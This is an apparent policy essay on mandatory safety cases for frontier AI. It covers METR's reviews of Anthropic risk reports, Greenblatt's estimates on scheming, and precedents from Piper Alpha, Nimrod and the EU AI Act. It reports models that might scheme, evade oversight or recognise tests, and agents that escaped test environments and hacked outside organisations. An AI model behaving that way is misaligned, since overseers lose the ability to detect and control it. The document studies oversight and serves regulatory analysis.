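A safety case can be wrong in a way that none of its ranges cover, for example because its authors missed a route or misunderstood how the model works. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, most of the remaining risk may come from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Their main example was the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

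Suppose a safety case claims a risk of 0.1%. A reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and that the risk would be 20% if it were. The total risk is

$$0.95\times0.1\% + 0.05\times20\% = 0.095\% + 1\% \approx 1.1\%$$

The case therefore fails a 1% limit, even though it claims a risk of only 0.1%. Almost all of the risk comes from the second term, so the total would still be slightly above 1% if the developer lowered its claim to one in a billion.

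American physicists made an error of this kind with a hydrogen bomb in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo test to release about as much energy as six million tonnes of TNT, but it released as much as 15 million tonnes would. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. More careful arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because they had left that lithium's reaction out of the calculation.

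The 20% in the example is the risk the reviewer would expect without the safety case, and people disagree about it more than about any other part of the estimate. A reviewer who puts it at 2% gets a total of about 0.2%, and the same safety case passes easily. Two honest reviewers can therefore agree on everything in a safety case and still disagree about whether it passes.

A second, independent argument would help a lot, as the Civil Aviation Authority recognised in its draft rule for air traffic software. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. The total risk in the example would then fall to about 0.15%. For AI, though, two arguments will often share an assumption. For example, arguments from good behaviour in tests and from monitoring both fail if the model can tell when someone is watching.

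### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews give the best picture so far of what happens when outsiders examine such an argument. Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) as "low". The previous edition rated it "very low", according to ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

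Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Much of the rest depends on this claim. Anthropic hasn't seen severely misaligned behaviour in its models, but that is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have shown signs of it. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that it may have underestimated these abilities, or how often models recognise tests.

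In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the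 public who read the report carefully would therefore have been too reassured.

An agreement based on limited capabilities has to be renewed for every stronger model, and METR had already failed to find the upper limit of the capabilities of Mythos 5, one of the report's two main models. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the argument will have to depend on the safeguards and the alignment training, the parts the reviewers found unconvincing.

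In its other reviews, METR also accepted, with reservations, that the risk was low. METR (2026) found the February edition's evidence on automated research inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) called several of the supporting claims weak but accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because the model had already been in use for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

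Given these verdicts, a regulator would probably have approved the models under a rule that the risk must be low, but should have rejected at least two of the reports under a rule that the developer must *demonstrate* that the risk is low. A mandate for safety cases is the second kind of rule, so on this evidence it would have held back models that the reviewers considered safe enough. Supporters of a mandate can reply that the companies would have written better reports if a release had depended on them, and they may be right.

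None of the reviews tested a numerical claim such as "below 1%". Anthropic called the risk "low" without giving a number, and METR agreed. One reader might take "low" to mean 3% and another 0.01%.

### How good are the reviewers?

If the final number rests on judgement, the regulator has to decide whose judgement to use and how to combine the estimates. One option is the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise. Roger Cooke's method also asks experts questions whose answers the organisers already know, and gives more weight to those who do well on them. Barrett, Fox and Krook tried to measure confidence in a safety case using a Delphi panel with AI models as the experts, so that other people could repeat the exercise exactly.

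The rule for combining estimates can decide the result. Suppose three reviewers put the risk from a model at 0.1%, 0.5% and 10%. Their average is about 3.5%, which exceeds a 1% limit, but their median is 0.5%, which passes. The average seems better for catastrophes, because the median would stay the same even if the third reviewer said 90%. But averaging also gives a single alarmed reviewer nearly a veto, so developers will care who is on the panel. The regulator would have to choose the rule before seeing any estimates.

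Cooke's method is also hard to apply here because there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about, whereas volcanologists can practise on past eruptions. The organisers would have to use related questions, such as how a model will score on next month's tests, and hope that people who answer these well are also good at judging the risk of disaster.

In *TASTE*, Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton (August 2026) tested AI models on something closer to a reviewer's job. They gave the models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing when there are only 92 pairs. The researchers estimated that a human expert would agree 77% of the time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) repeated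 the test with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it.

So a regulator shouldn't yet let AI models decide whether a safety argument is good, although they may be useful for checking sums and searching records. The human figure of 77% isn't very reassuring either, since it implies that experts disagree with the accepted answer almost a quarter of the time. If five reviewers were each that accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of them would be right about 92% of the time. In practice their mistakes would be related, because people who work on AI safety read the same papers and often trained together.

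*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may themselves be wrong, and judging a research proposal is only roughly like judging a safety case. *Tampered ML* (2026) avoids the first problem by taking experiment designs from published papers, making altered versions with flaws in the method, and asking models to pick the sound one. A regulator could test its reviewers the same way, by planting errors in old safety cases and counting how many each reviewer finds. This would give it some evidence for the 5% in the earlier calculation, which otherwise has to come from intuition.

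### Can anyone make a strong enough case in time?

Greenblatt proposed a limit of 0.25% for the whole industry but predicted that companies would probably fail to meet it. In January 2025, he estimated that if, within four years, a company built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything, there was less than a 20% chance that the company could produce a "high-assurance" safety case for it. Such a safety case is a thorough and auditable argument that the risk is very low.

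One of Greenblatt's reasons is that the company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments, even in their highest-priority operations, and he thought no company was likely to manage that within four years. Another is scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while secretly working towards goals of its own. Greenblatt thought very favourable evidence could lower his probability of scheming to about 3%, but he saw only about a 15% chance of getting such evidence. Even then, the company would have to reduce the risk roughly another twelvefold, for example by showing that its safeguards would stop a scheming model. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would be impossible without crippling the company's ability to compete.

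A 1% limit is easier to meet. Starting from 3%, the company would need only a threefold reduction, and Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that a fourfold reduction would be infeasible. But this assumes the favourable evidence and covers only scheming. He thought safety cases for a 5% risk were more viable, though they would probably still need the same protection against theft.

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at the research organisation Redwood Research, doubted that safety engineering was the right field to copy. He argued that aircraft engineers use safety cases to manage very complicated machines made of parts they understand, whereas an AI system may be fairly simple in outline but its main part is a model that nobody understands and that might be working against its owners. In the debate that followed, a defender of his argument suggested that a developer could still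 make a case for a risk of around 1–5%, even for very powerful and poorly understood models. The developer would combine partial measures such as tight controls, monitoring, and experiments in which researchers deliberately train misaligned models to see how misalignment arises. The defender called 1–5% a horrifying level of risk that might be worth taking only in an emergency, such as an impending war.

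The two positions are less opposed than they look. Greenblatt was asking for a risk of 0.25%, under time pressure, for AI that outperforms the best people. The more hopeful estimate allows a risk of up to 5% and excludes arbitrarily powerful systems. A 1% limit falls between them, at the strict end of what the optimist thought possible.

Since then, companies have at least started writing the documents. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible, and they published METR's review with the report. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, and METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Greenblatt had doubted that companies would produce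 rigorous cases, and METR's criticisms suggest that the cases still lack rigour.

Greenblatt also predicted that companies wouldn't pause for long if they couldn't make the case. The evidence on this is mixed. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's latest safety framework drops its earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. That is more than one would expect from Greenblatt's argument, though far short of the years-long pause he thought a high-assurance case would require.

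The optimist's measures, which include monitoring and tight control, have also had their first serious trials. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, and a simple configuration mistake has already let models get out of test environments. These failures happened with models that METR considered too weak to cause a catastrophe, so companies still have some time to fix them. But nearly two of Greenblatt's four years have passed, and no company has convinced outside reviewers with a published case for a stated probability.

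### What a regulator can check when it can't verify the number

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR says she thinks talk of "verifying" safety cases is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence by forming and testing their own hypotheses about the risk. She also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the company.

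Published reports can omit important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. A regulator with legal powers could read that evidence itself, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access. But other scientists would still have to rely on someone else's account of the evidence.

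A regulator can check many of the facts behind the estimate, even if nobody can verify the final probability. The easiest to check are matters of record, such as whether the filters were on, how many people answered the survey and which documents a search covered. METR found the miscounted survey answer this way. These checks are useful because a company that gets simple facts wrong has probably made mistakes in the harder parts too.

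A regulator can also measure some safeguards directly. It could run 300 staged attacks against the company's monitoring system without telling the staff. If the monitors caught all of them, it could conclude with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind. This test has an advantage over testing the model, since the regulator chooses the attacks and can keep them realistic. It still wouldn't cover methods the regulator hadn't thought of, some of which a very capable model might invent.

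The regulator should rerun the developer's calculation with its own inputs. In the power grid example, raising any one row to the top of its range doesn't push the central estimate above 1%, but raising all four together can. Reviewers should therefore spend their time on what could make the rows wrong at the same time, and much less on whether the 5% in the third row should be 6%.

A regulator could also require developers to make predictions that can soon be checked. Before a release, a company might give 90% ranges for how long outsiders will take to get past the safeguards, how many accounts it will ban for dangerous requests, and how the next model will score on a set of tests. If the true values fall inside those ranges only half the time, the regulator has good reason to widen every range in the company's next safety case. If they fall inside nine times out of ten, the company has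 shown that it understands its models' everyday behaviour. It could still be wrong about the risk of a catastrophe, which may depend on abilities that no earlier model had.

Finally, the regulator can require some measures regardless of the estimated risk, as all five industries surveyed by Touzet and colleagues do. It could require companies to run hacking tests on networks with no physical connection to the internet, or require two people to approve any transfer of a model's weights. The AI Security Institute no longer allows internet access by default in its own hacking tests. An inspector can check compliance with such rules without knowing whether the risk is 0.1% or 3%, and the rules would still help if the safety case turned out to be wrong.

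## How required safety cases have worked in other industries

British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since 1993. The requirement followed a disaster on Piper Alpha, a large North Sea platform, that killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. The night shift started a pump without knowing that other workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Flammable liquid leaked out and exploded, and oil and gas from neighbouring platforms kept feeding the fire.

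Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. In 1990 he recommended that every installation have a safety case, which its operator or owner would write and the regulator would have to accept, according to Miles Burger's official review, *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations* (2019). The Department of Energy had regulated offshore safety while also promoting oil production. In 1991 responsibility for offshore safety passed to HSE, which had no stake in production.

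### How the British regime works

The regulations came into force in May 1993, and HSE described their first two years in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). A company has to write a separate case for each installation. It must show that its management systems are good enough to ensure that it complies with safety law, and that it has reduced, or will reduce, the risk to workers from major accidents to as low as reasonably practicable. Companies had six months to submit cases for existing installations, and they submitted all 216 on time. HSE then had two years to assess them. After November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted case.

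HSE's assessors send the company an "issue note" when something worries them. If the note is at the most serious level, the company must resolve the issue before HSE will accept the case. By March 1995, HSE had sent 13 notes at that level and 575 at the next level down. A company that disagrees with a rejection can ask HSE's most senior officials to review it. Once HSE accepts a case, the company must follow it and revise it when the installation changes. Inspectors use the accepted case to plan their visits.

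In a sample of safety cases, about 10% of the notes led to tangible safety improvements. Companies answered the rest by clarifying the argument or sending more information. The improvements cost up to £8 million, and on one floating platform the company replaced six mooring lines. HSE also thought that companies had fixed many problems before submitting their safety cases, because they knew someone would read them critically, but it couldn't measure this.

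HSE had not issued a final refusal of any safety case by March 1995. But the threat of refusal led the owner of one drilling rig to withdraw its case and stop offering the rig in Britain. The owner had failed to show that the risks were tolerable and wouldn't commit to upgrading the rig.

HSE's guidance for its inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, says that acceptance of a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". Where the law requires a company to "demonstrate" something, the company has to show it rather than prove it. HSE doesn't verify the information before accepting the case, but checks it later through inspections. The offshore regime is therefore a precedent for making companies present a reasoned argument, but a much weaker one for having a regulator certify that the risk is below a stated number.

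The regime was expensive. In a study for HSE, researchers at Aberdeen University estimated that companies had spent £1.2–1.4 billion on safety cases and the resulting work by the end of 1995, or about £6 million for each existing installation. That was near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast.

### Did accidents fall?

Hansard (1999), the record of the British parliament, contains yearly figures for deaths in oil and gas extraction. Not counting Piper Alpha, 50 people died in the seven years before the regulations, or about seven a year. In the next five years, 12 died, or between two and three a year. Major injuries roughly halved, though the rules for reporting them changed in 1996.

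The safety cases may deserve only part of the credit for this. Deaths had already dropped to one in 1993–94, when HSE had barely begun to assess the safety cases. Companies had been making their platforms safer since 1988, partly because Piper Alpha had shocked them and partly because a separate law made them install emergency shutdown valves. Some had read Cullen's report and started on safety cases before they had to. Nine of the 21 companies in the Aberdeen survey said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others credited Cullen's report.

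Deaths are also a poor measure of how well safety cases serve their purpose, which is to prevent major disasters. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the regime at HSE, points out in his *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that ordinary workplace injuries don't correlate with major disasters. A company can get better at preventing falls without getting better at preventing explosions.

Counting the disasters themselves doesn't help much, because there are so few. Britain hasn't had another one like Piper Alpha. But suppose that, under the old rules, such a disaster would have happened once every 20 years on average. The chance of getting through the 33 years since 1993 without one would then be

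$$e^{-33/20} \approx 19\%$$

So even if the new rules had achieved nothing, there would be almost a one in five chance of a record this good.

HSE tried to get around this by using the risk estimates in the safety cases. For 13 installations, the companies' figures implied four deaths a year before planned improvements and 1.2 afterwards, a fall of 70%. Three old platforms accounted for most of the fall. These were predictions by companies that wanted HSE's approval, and HSE acknowledged that there were commercial reasons for some of the improvements.

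Leaks of oil and gas are probably the best available measure of safety, since a large one can cause an explosion and they are common enough to count. HSE counted 91 leaks in 2021, but only four deaths in the preceding ten years. Acheampong and colleagues at Aberdeen found that leaks fell significantly between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the type, age and location of the installation, the depth of the water and other factors. The industry clearly got safer under the regime. But the data begin two years after the regulations came into force, so they can't show whether leaks were already falling before then.

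Burger's 2019 review concluded that the regime was still "fit for purpose", based on surveys in which 45 of 49 people agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major accident hazards. All 49 were company representatives, safety representatives or HSE inspectors, so they had experience of the regime but also reasons to defend it. One of the few dissenters complained that hardly anyone reads a safety case.

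Overall, the evidence suggests the regime helped, but nobody can say by how much. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, take seriously the objection that writing one may even do harm.

### Nimrod

RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft circled over Piper Alpha in 1988 to help coordinate the rescue. On 2 September 2006, one of them caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air and exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe.

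The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the crash. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". In the executive summary of his *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

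The Nimrod safety case took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. When BAE handed over its part of the work, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% unclassified. The defence company QinetiQ, which was the independent adviser, also failed to catch the errors.

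Haddon-Cave later described the wider problem in a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). He said safety cases had become long and obscure. Organisations paid contractors to write them, left out the people who operated the equipment, and then put them on a shelf. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the procedure and gave little attention to whether the aircraft was safe.

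Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, of which the government accepted 80, according to his *Nimrod Review* (2009) statement. The ministry set up an independent airworthiness authority and a new system that made named people responsible for safety. Haddon-Cave also wanted military safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written by the organisation itself. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe, but the defence authorities rejected the new name.

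The Nimrod had no outside regulator, as defenders of safety cases can fairly point out. The ministry owned the aircraft, managed the safety case and decided whether it was good enough. That is closer to an AI company reviewing its own risk report than to HSE reviewing an oil company's case. But the lack of a regulator doesn't excuse the independent adviser, and AI companies also choose and pay some of their reviewers.

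### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks a basic problem with safety cases is that they require people to argue why a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she describes how this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an argument and overlook evidence against it. In *NYTimes* (2014), part of a mailing-list debate among safety engineers, she added that reviewers have the same bias. She also doubted that American regulators could get the expertise to judge a different argument from every company.

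Leveson prefers rules based on past accidents. She argues that a company that has to follow a fixed procedure can't select which evidence the regulator sees. That is true, but the people who wrote the procedure had to decide what was dangerous, and they could have been biased too. Wilkinson replies that a rule also contains a safety argument, roughly "follow these rules and you will be safe".

Wilkinson's main answer to the bias is a regulator that rigorously challenges the document, a role he thinks Leveson neglects. Matthew Squair, an engineer in the same debate, asked for "pitiless non-advocate reviews". HSE's assessors did push back, as its hundreds of issue notes show. But its 2005 guidance told inspectors to use professional judgement "rather than extensive scrutiny" when deciding whether a company had demonstrated something, which seems less rigorous than what Squair wanted. A reviewer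 who reads only what the company wrote may also struggle to identify what is missing.

Squair would trust a safety case more if the people writing it had to argue that the system is *unsafe*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) makes the milder demand that a good case examine why the system may be unsafe. This counters the bias more directly than a review does, because someone has to look for problems. It will work badly if the company gives the job to a junior employee whose boss wants to release the product. The paid outsiders whom Clymer and colleagues propose for AI would have a better incentive, but they would need to see the company's internal evidence.

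Some defenders also point out that a company is supposed to update its safety case as it learns more. Updating helps if new information can show that the safety case was wrong, such as when a platform has three leaks in a year after its safety case predicted one in ten years. Otherwise the company may only make the document longer. Participants in Burger's review said that safety cases kept growing and were becoming harder to use.

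Leveson seems right about confirmation bias, and *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes avoiding it as extremely difficult or even impossible. But her objection is a better reason for hiring hostile reviewers than for abandoning safety cases. A developer that only has to publish test results can also choose flattering ones, and a reviewer has less to challenge without an argument.

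### The American alternative

American offshore regulation relied much more on detailed rules. According to a 2010 summary by CSIS, a company got approval by completing a checklist of requirements, which left the regulator to work out the risk. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion and fire killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

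William Reilly, who co-chaired the national commission on the spill, recommended something like the North Sea's safety cases. Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US* reported that he also supported a request for another $358 million for the regulator, which he said had to be as sophisticated as the industry. The government compromised by keeping many detailed rules and requiring companies to run safety and environmental management systems. *The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014) describes these systems as mimicking many principles of safety cases, but companies didn't need the regulator to accept a safety case before drilling.

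In a 2016 draft report, the Chemical Safety Board found that the changes still didn't put enough responsibility on companies or give the regulator enough power to oversee them before an accident, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB* (2016). Wilkinson advised the board's investigation, so his defence of the British system and the board's criticism of the American one aren't fully independent.

One blowout doesn't show that the British approach is safer, either. Australia already required safety cases when its Montara well blew out in August 2009 and leaked for more than ten weeks, though nobody died. Leveson claimed that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that North Sea data don't support her claim.

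The best American example for Leveson's side is probably the navy's nuclear submarines. After the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, the navy introduced a programme of strict requirements for the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface. It hasn't lost a submarine certified under that programme. Wilkinson answers that one organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, while many companies run offshore installations that differ widely. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and their models have a lot in common, so fixed rules are more feasible than they were offshore. But few rules about AI models would stay useful for decades, as a rule about a submarine's pipes can.

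### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

When HSE began to assess safety cases, it had a long accident record to draw on, installations that changed slowly, skilled inspectors, and the power to refuse permission to operate. Nobody has tested how much each of these mattered, but it's hard to see how the regime could have worked without any of them.

**Oil companies had a long accident record to learn from**, with decades of fires, blowouts and leaks. AI developers have only smaller incidents, such as the four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems. If every developer had to report such incidents using the same definitions, a regulator could track them much as Britain's Health and Safety Executive tracks leaks. This would partly make up for the lack of a long record, but only for the kinds of accident that give some warning.

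**Stable designs.** One of the 13 installations in HSE's risk study started up in 1968 and was still operating in the mid-1990s. An operator now has to submit its safety case at least three months before it intends to start operating, which is a short wait for a platform that will run for 30 years. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, and its abilities can change without a new training run. Touzet and colleagues also point out that AI developers have no blueprint for a model like the one engineers have for a platform.

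HSE had trouble reviewing even platforms at the design stage. Some of the first 13 design cases arrived too late to affect their projects, because companies waited until they had enough detail to write about. An AI developer that has to submit a case before training will face a worse version of this problem, since it won't yet know what the model can do.

Frontier AI models clearly fail this condition. A company's security, monitoring and procedures for reporting problems probably change more slowly. Most of the oil managers in the Aberdeen survey thought the biggest improvements after Piper Alpha had been in procedures, attitudes and management, so the part of an AI safety case that covers how the company operates could be worth having even if the part about the model is soon out of date.

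**Skilled inspectors.** Wilkinson thinks British and Australian regulators had higher status and better pay than American ones, at least in the past. An AI regulator would have to compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments still had to build the capacity to review AI safety cases. The AI Security Institute and METR now have capable people, but far too few to examine every important model closely. METR also depends on companies for access.

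Paying for the review of safety cases need not be an obstacle. When Britain updated its offshore rules in 2015, the regulator charged companies about £2.6 million to assess 320 revised safety cases, or roughly £8,000 each. A frontier AI developer could easily afford a fee a hundred times higher, though training the inspectors would take longer than raising the money.

**Legal power to refuse.** No AI law yet makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept its safety case. A legislature could change that with a single act, so in principle this is the easiest condition to meet. But the threat of refusal also has to be credible. It is credible in the North Sea because an oil company can't move an oilfield, so it has to satisfy HSE or give up the oil.

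The owner of the drilling rig that left Britain could take it elsewhere, and AI companies can similarly release a model in another country if Britain refuses it. The rig no longer endangered British workers once it left, but a model released abroad could still help someone attack Britain.

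## What laws in force require

The operator of a North Sea platform must argue to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) that the risks of that particular installation are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and HSE can refuse to let the platform operate. To compare an AI law with this regime, we can ask whether the developer must argue that a particular model is safe enough, to whom, against what standard, and whether the state can refuse permission.

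In early December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 were the two laws in force written for developers of the most capable models. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case, though mostly through a code that companies can choose not to sign.

### The European Union

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models "with systemic risk" in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

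None of these duties sets a maximum acceptable level of risk. A company that cuts a risk from 10% to 5% has mitigated it, but the Act doesn't specify whether the company must reduce it further.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and companies may sign, gives the details. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Each signatory must write and justify its own criteria, since the Code doesn't define "acceptable".

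The criteria are normally "systemic risk tiers", which are capability thresholds. The company must be able to measure them, and at least one tier must be above what the model can do. Companies have to use tiers for the four risks that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They can choose to add risk estimates to the tiers. So the Code bases its criteria on capability and requires an argument that a model within a given tier is acceptably safe, which is the argument Buhl and colleagues wanted safety cases to supply.

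Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may do so in words, and the Code's examples include "moderate" and "critical". A company may instead give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. A report that calls the risk "low", as Anthropic's does, could therefore satisfy this part of the Code.

The Code also requires a safety margin. Suppose a company decides that its current safeguards are good enough for any model that completes fewer than half of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 38%. Outside testers have previously got scores about eight points higher than the company's own, and the company expects better software around the model to add another ten points within a few months. The model could then reach 56%, so the company should add safeguards before releasing it. The Code lists both reasons for a margin,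 along with the possibility that someone will bypass the safeguards or switch them off. But it requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so a less careful company could choose two points and defend that choice.

### The model report

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how the company decided to go ahead.

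This is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. It has the four parts that Buhl and colleagues ask for, since the company also has to describe the model and its expected uses and provide the evidence. The evidence includes the results of every relevant test and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. If no independent evaluator took part, the company must explain why.

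The rules for updating the report are strict for a voluntary code. The Code lists access to additional tools as a reason for an update, which covers the earlier example of a developer that connected its chat assistant to laboratory equipment without new training. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish the update before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

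Feakins and colleagues would still object that the safety argument comes too late. The Code requires lighter tests throughout development, but the full assessment is due only before release, so a developer could make every important design decision first and write the justification afterwards.

By the time the AI Office reads a company's report, millions of people will often be using the model already, because signatories to the Code don't wait for anyone to accept their reports. The company must give the Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, which could mean the same day. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days later, but the company must send an interim version with the justification without delay. British offshore operators, by contrast, submit their safety cases at least three months before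 they intend to start.

### If a company doesn't sign

The AI Act applies whether or not a company signs the Code of Practice. A company that doesn't sign may comply by other methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but it has to show the Commission that those methods are adequate. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, while xAI said it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter.

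Signing the Code has some advantages. The Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that it may send other companies more requests for information. Under the Act, it must also take into account a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. But signing isn't a safe harbour, because the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

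The law is less clear about what a company outside the Code must argue. Such a company must show that it tested its model and mitigated the risks, but the four duties don't explicitly require it to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission could reasonably treat the Code as a benchmark and expect something equivalent to a model report. A company could reasonably dispute that, and no court has yet decided the matter.

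### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

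The EU can refuse a model only after its release. Before the Commission can make a company add safeguards, it needs an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The model stays on sale if the Commission hasn't finished evaluating it or can't tell whether the danger is real. So although the company has to write the argument that its model is safe, the government bears most of the burden of proof if it wants to stop it.

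The first use of these powers, in October, concerned incidents at AI companies and had little to do with model reports. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

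Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. It may also matter whether the companies were already selling the models involved. Signatories to the Code commit to assessing risks during development too, but a voluntary code can't extend the law it is meant to explain. If the companies' reading is right, a model that a developer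 keeps for its own use could fall almost entirely outside the Act, however dangerous it is.

### California

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks from models that only its staff use. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders took part.

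California requires a framework and a risk assessment. The developer has to disclose what it found and how it made its decisions, but it doesn't have to argue that the model is safe enough, and the law sets no limit on the risk. The law doesn't require an outside audit either, and a developer that hardly uses outside assessors can comply by saying so.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework, fails to publish what the law requires, or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly sales would be $1.5 billion.

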